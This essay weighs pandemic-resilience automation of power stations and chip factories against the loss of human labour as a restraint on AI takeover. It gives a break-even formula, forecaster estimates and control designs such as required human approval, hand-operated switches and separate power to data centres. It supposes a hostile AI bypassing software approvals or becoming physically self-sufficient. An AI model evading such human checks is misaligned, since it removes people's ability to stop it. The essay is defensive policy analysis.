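A government deciding whether to automate its power stations has to compare an outbreak that may never come with an AI, or a ruler, that may never turn hostile. A programme is worthwhile if the pandemic harm it prevents exceeds the AI harm it adds, after multiplying each by how bad it would be. To write this as a formula, let:

- $P$ be the chance of a pandemic that would bring down basic services
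- $r$ be the share of that chance the programme removes
- $A$ be the extra chance of an AI catastrophe if human labour no longer restrained AI at all
- $d$ be the share of that restraint the programme removes
- $w$ be how many times worse the AI catastrophe would be than the collapse.

The programme is worthwhile when

$$Pr > wAd.$$

Both chances have to cover the same period, say twenty years, and $r$ and $d$ count only the programme's counterfactual effect. If robots would have replaced a grid crew in March anyway, a programme that replaces it in January is responsible only for the benefit and harm of those two months.

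### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance of a pandemic that causes a collapse, and that the programme would cut this risk by a quarter, or 0.25 percentage points. Suppose also that the risk of AI takeover is 5%, and that AI's need for human physical labour gives some protection, which would add 1 percentage point to the risk if lost completely. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, the programme breaks even when it removes 25% of this protection. If an AI catastrophe is ten times as bad, the programme breaks even at 2.5%.

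The table changes one input at a time and shows how much of the limit the programme could remove before doing more harm than good.

| Change to the example | Break-even share of the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| The chance of the pandemic is 0.1% | 2.5% |
| The programme cuts the pandemic risk by only 5% | 5% |
| The takeover risk is 25% | 5% |
| Labour limits only a fiftieth of the takeover risk | Over 100%, so the programme always passes |
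| An AI catastrophe is ten times as bad | 2.5% |

Several of these changes move the break-even point by a factor of five or ten, but the share of the limit that a programme removes varies far more, from almost nothing to almost everything. Automating farms might remove 0.1% of the limit, which passes in every row. A programme that replaces the last few workers in power stations and chip factories might remove half of it, and fails in every row but one. The answer therefore usually depends on which jobs are automated, and a planner has much more control over that than over the chance of a pandemic.

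A harder, intermediate case is a government order for 20,000 humanoid robots in 2026, which might bring robot production forward by about four months. If human labour would otherwise remain a check on AI for ten years, and each month of that check is equally valuable, the order removes about 3% of its value. On these assumptions, the order is justified if the two catastrophes are equally bad, but not if an AI catastrophe is ten times as bad.

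The robots' benefit also depends on what other protection the country has bought. If respirators had already halved the pandemic risk, the same robots would lower it by only 0.125 points, and the break-even share would fall to 12.5%. Since the simplest reusable respirators would cost less than $50 per vital worker, it makes sense to buy them first and then work out what robots would add.

How much worse an AI catastrophe would be than a collapse depends partly on ethical views. If a collapse would kill 1 billion people and a takeover would kill all 8 billion, $w$ is 8 for someone who counts only people alive today and much higher for someone who also counts future generations. It could be below 1 if the AI took control but left most people alive and reasonably comfortable.

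The rule is incomplete because it lacks a similar term for misuse and does not count the benefit of projects that make an AI less likely to release a disease.

### What forecasters think

People have tried to estimate both risks, but rarely in a form that fits the rule. The most recent AI figures come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and the public in May and June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at physical as well as mental tasks, so the labour check would be disappearing as the danger grew.

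For biological catastrophes of the same size, 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* cites median forecasts of about 1% to 3% by 2100, from a tournament held in 2022. The specialists in that tournament were not always the more worried group. For natural diseases, the superforecasters gave 1% and the biorisk experts 0.85%, according to Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

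Suppose the biological risk is 2% and the other inputs stay as they were. If AI progress is slow, the programme passes even if it removes the whole limit. If progress is rapid, it breaks even at 25%, as in the example. However, neither risk estimate covers exactly the event used in the rule. The Black Death killed about a tenth of the world's population without destabilising civilisation worldwide, as 80,000 Hours notes, although modern cities depend on far more complicated supply chains. The two estimates may also overlap, because an AI-designed disease could count towards both.

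Other forecasts cover smaller outbreaks over shorter periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 biology and biosecurity experts in 2025. Their median estimate for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most of them did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

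In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters about a similar outbreak in 2028. The median forecast was again 0.3%, although one might have expected it to be nearer 1.5%. It fell to 0.2% after the forecasters learned that AI had not helped novices much in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Forecasters in the first survey disagreed widely. A quarter gave 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more, at least 200 times as much.

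Estimates of the risk also depend heavily on how the event is defined. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers only attackers working alone, and estimates that AI help could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows a consensus of 7% for a serious biological event caused by bioengineering before 2030, but that question includes diseases of animals and crops.

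AI forecasts have the same problem. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. After reading one another's reasons and having a chance to revise their estimates, the experts thought 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new precautions. A loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, and a single bad hurricane can cost that much, which helps explain why these results sound far more alarming than the 2026 survey's. The 18% figure for AI concentrating power in a few hands is still relevant to misuse. So is the 2026 survey's median forecast that, if AI progress is rapid, there is a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies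 will become authoritarian by 2040.

Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, estimated a 9.7% chance that AI will kill more than a million people in one year within the next decade, with a range from 1% to 40%. Half of the AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave at least a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, but Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the survey framed the question. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reported that most researchers worried about other things when they described their concerns in their own words. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has suggested a 10% to 20% chance of an AI catastrophe, but he told CNN that anybody who gives such numbers is "just making a wild guess", as Axios reported.

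None of these forecasts separately estimates how much AI risk human labour prevents, so a planner who trusted all of them would still have to guess $A$.

### Four policies

Because these estimates are so imprecise, reasonable people can favour quite different policies. One is to automate now, because pandemics are the more immediate danger. They have killed tens of millions of people, while no AI has taken over a country. 80,000 Hours ranks AI as the somewhat more pressing problem but accepts that the risks from AI are more speculative. During COVID-19, Jacobstein, in *Robotics for Human Resilience*, called the ability to do physical work remotely a hallmark of resilient operations. AdamSmithWorks' *Fighting COVID-19 with Pretty Machines* also described workplace robots as partial insurance against future shutdowns.

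The same AdamSmithWorks essay notes that even Tesla's highly automated plants had to close because of the danger to human supervisors. Partial automation still fails if the few people left on site are unprotected, and full automation takes the longest to build. If a pandemic is the nearer danger, that favours the quickest remedy, which is usually a respirator. The historical record is also less helpful than it looks, because the outbreak most likely to empty a power station is an engineered one, and the world has no more experience of that than of AI takeover.

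A second policy is to protect workers first. This keeps people alive without reducing an AI's need for them, so $d$ is close to zero and even a modest benefit passes the test. It may also make a pandemic less useful to a hostile AI as a threat or a weapon.

But protecting workers helps only if they turn up and somebody notices the outbreak in time. It also doesn't stop companies from replacing them for ordinary commercial reasons. A government could give every grid operator an excellent respirator in 2027 and still have few grid operators left in 2035.

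This leads to a third view, that nobody should rely on human labour as a safeguard because commerce will erode it anyway. Cotra expects commerce to do so, and told 80,000 Hours that in the early 2030s AI may outperform the best human experts at every remote task. Such AI could use human labour to build robots and, within perhaps a year or two, do all the physical work needed to make more AI. She also thinks developers should put safety measures in place before AI becomes self-sufficient.

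If she is right, a government would do better to work on making AI safe than on counting power-station crews. But the year or two in which very capable AI still needs people is when people would learn how such AI behaves, so losing four months of that period could be much worse than losing four months of an ordinary decade.

The claim that companies will automate anyway is also a weaker argument for pandemic automation than it seems. If companies would have replaced 90% of the same workers at about the same time, the programme adds only a tenth as much AI risk, but it also prevents only a tenth as much pandemic harm. Both sides of the inequality shrink by the same factor, so the answer stays the same. Commercial automation changes the answer only if it would replace workers in some jobs and not others. The programme would then make most of its difference, good or bad, in the jobs that companies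 leave alone, so those are the ones to examine.

The last policy is to preserve the labour check deliberately to buy time. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes some proposals for slowing or averting the loss of human influence, according to a passage quoted in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey provides some support for the value of time, since optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk by leaving policy and society less time to adapt. To buy time, a government could, for example, require a minimum crew at every large power station and chip factory.

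Such a rule would keep people in jobs that could kill them in an outbreak, so it would be hard to defend unless the government also protected them. It would also raise costs. Other countries might not follow, which is a serious weakness in guarding against AI takeover, because an AI needs only one complete production chain somewhere in the world. This matters less for misuse, because a country's own crews restrain its rulers whatever happens abroad. Delaying the automation of power stations by ten years would also achieve little if AI developers made no progress on safety in that time.

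Some of these policies are compatible. A government could protect its workers without treating them as its main defence against AI, and also decline to fund the robots that would replace the last workers.

### Developing the safer remedy first

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed speeding up technologies that reduce catastrophic risks and slowing down those that increase them, because the order in which technologies arrive can matter even if all of them arrive eventually. This approach is now called differential technology development. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related idea called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. It puts more weight on acceleration and favours technologies that help people protect themselves without giving a central authority power over them.

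Both ideas give a planner a reason to rank remedies that look equally good against a disease. One way to rank them is to ask what a dictator or hostile AI could do with each. A million spare respirators could protect many supporters, while a million general-purpose robots could also run factories, repair power lines and perhaps guard a palace.

Respirators and germicidal lamps are also good defences against disease. 80,000 Hours reports that Kevin Esvelt and others expect the best protection against engineered pandemics to come from physics and engineering. An attacker can design a pathogen to evade a vaccine, but any pathogen still has to enter the body, and a good filter can stop one that nobody has seen before.

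Even if general-purpose robots are inevitable, it matters whether protective equipment arrives before they do. Suppose every vital worker has good protective equipment by 2028 and capable repair robots arrive in 2035. For the seven years in between, the country has some defence against a pandemic and keeps human labour as a check on AI. If the government instead spent the money on bringing the robots forward to 2034, the country would have neither equipment nor robots for the first six of those years, and would then lose the labour check a year earlier.

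Critics could object that almost any technology is defensive in some situations. A robot-run power station is a defence against disease, and a respirator could protect the staff of a company that had released a disease. Governments are also bad at predicting how people will use an invention. These are good reasons to be cautious about banning or delaying robots. They are weaker reasons against buying respirators first, because a government can do that without slowing anything down.

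### Designs that might serve both purposes

Some designs try to keep services running through an outbreak while leaving people an essential part in them. Sharma and Pursiainen describe four ways of dividing control between people and AI in infrastructure:

- The AI runs by itself within fixed safety limits. This suits tasks such as balancing a power grid from one millisecond to the next, for which people are too slow.
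- A person supervises and can take over. This suits steady operation and predicting when machines will need maintenance.
- A person must approve each important action before it happens. This suits restoring or reconfiguring a service after a failure.
- People set the goals and limits, and the AI works within them. This suits crises, when somebody has to make political and ethical choices.

Required approval preserves more of the labour check than supervision does, because the plant has to wait if people withhold it.

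Approval also has an advantage in a pandemic because people can give it from home, although they may be too ill to do so. Suppose five people can approve a restart, and each independently has a 30% chance of being unavailable. If any two of them are enough, the restart can go ahead 97% of the time. Requiring four lowers that to 53%, but a ruler or hostile AI would then have to win over four people instead of two. Approval is also a weaker check than needing people to do the physical work, because an attacker who controls the software might bypass it. Sharma and Pursiainen discuss a partial remedy in recent technical guidance, which is to surround AI-controlled equipment with safety devices that contain no AI.

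Protecting crews with respirators, clean air and safe housing preserves human labour as a check on AI, but in a real pandemic some workers will still catch the disease. If 100,000 electricity workers stayed at their posts and 1% of them caught a disease that killed 30% of its victims, 300 would die. Robots might have saved them, but a long power cut would probably kill far more people.

**Local manual control** means valves and switches that people on site can operate without software. Sharma and Pursiainen would accept more autonomy only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time. In an outbreak, somebody would have to stay close enough to reach the valves. Running a plant by hand also takes more people, who could infect one another.

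**Automation used only in emergencies** is a possible compromise in which crews would run the plant in ordinary years and robots would take over when an outbreak made the site too dangerous. But stored robots tend to become outdated, and Sharma and Pursiainen would most want people in command during an unfamiliar crisis. A country that relied on this design would be putting barely tested machines in charge of its power stations during an emergency. It would also need a way to end the arrangement. A law could make the machines' permission expire after thirty days unless the legislature renewed it, but a legislature might struggle to meet during a lethal outbreak.

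**Separating the data-centre power supply** from the supply for other users would let operators cut off a hostile AI without cutting off a hospital. Building separate power stations and transmission lines would be very expensive, but a separate set of hand-operated switches might provide much of the same protection. Cutting power to data centres during a pandemic would still hurt people, because data centres carry the video calls, medical records and remote controls that let people stay at home. Officials would therefore need to know which ones the hostile AI was using. Complete separation would also stop a region from sharing spare power between homes and data centres when generators failed.

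Using several suppliers reduces the chance that one flaw disables everything. Suppose each supplier's control software has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can exploit. If one supplier equips three regions, there is a 10% chance of losing all three. If three suppliers equip one region each, and their flaws are independent, that chance falls to 0.1%, but the chance of losing at least one region rises from 10% to 27%. In a pandemic, the regions would also find it harder to help one another, because a technician who knew one system might be unable to repair another and the spare parts might not fit.

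**Drills without AI** maintain those manual skills. In ordinary years they add wage costs and cause some disruption, and a utility would probably have to suspend any that brought the crew together once an outbreak began. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend investing in simulators as well as exercises, and operators could use some simulators from home.

Manual control and drills would be useful even if no AI ever turned hostile. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

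A waterworks could combine several of these designs fairly cheaply. It could automate the chemical dosing so that one operator can cover a shift alone, give that operator a powered respirator, and keep hand-operated valves that the crew practises using. This would protect the water supply about as well as many robots would, and the plant would still need its crew. A power station could do something similar with a larger crew. These measures would not be enough if a disease were so frightening that even well-protected crews refused to come in, because then only machines could keep the power on.

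### Counting the people AI needs

A planner needs some idea of how much a project reduces AI's dependence on people to apply the decision rule. Cotra's proposal to track that dependence would help. In Cotra and Lee's interview, she suggested starting by finding out how physically automated the Taiwanese chip-maker TSMC is today, and how automated each step of power production is. Researchers would record what people do and what robots do, then do the same for the rest of the AI production chain. She also wants to know how much special expertise the remaining workers need.

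A useful count of the people AI depends on would cover several periods and show how many people could do each essential job. AI might need only a few thousand people to keep running for the next week but millions for the next decade, because chip factories matter much more over the longer period. Counting the people who could do each job matters because the total could stay the same while a few irreplaceable specialists became replaceable.

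Pandemic planning and preserving human labour as a check on AI require much of the same information. To decide who gets the first respirators, planners must know which workers the electricity grid depends on, how long it can run without them, and who could replace them. One survey could serve both purposes. A government could then require every automation project to estimate how many jobs it would remove from the AI production chain. It might also set a minimum workforce for that chain in advance, such as 100,000 people worldwide, and stop funding the automation of the remaining jobs if the number fell below it.

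Companies may refuse to say how few people their factories need, especially during a dispute with a union. Publishing the finished map in full would also be dangerous, because an attacker could use it to choose whom to threaten, bribe or kill. Researchers could publish totals and keep the details confidential, as governments do with some weaknesses in their power grids. Even a rough total would show whether AI still depends on tens of millions of people, as Cotra guesses, or on far fewer.
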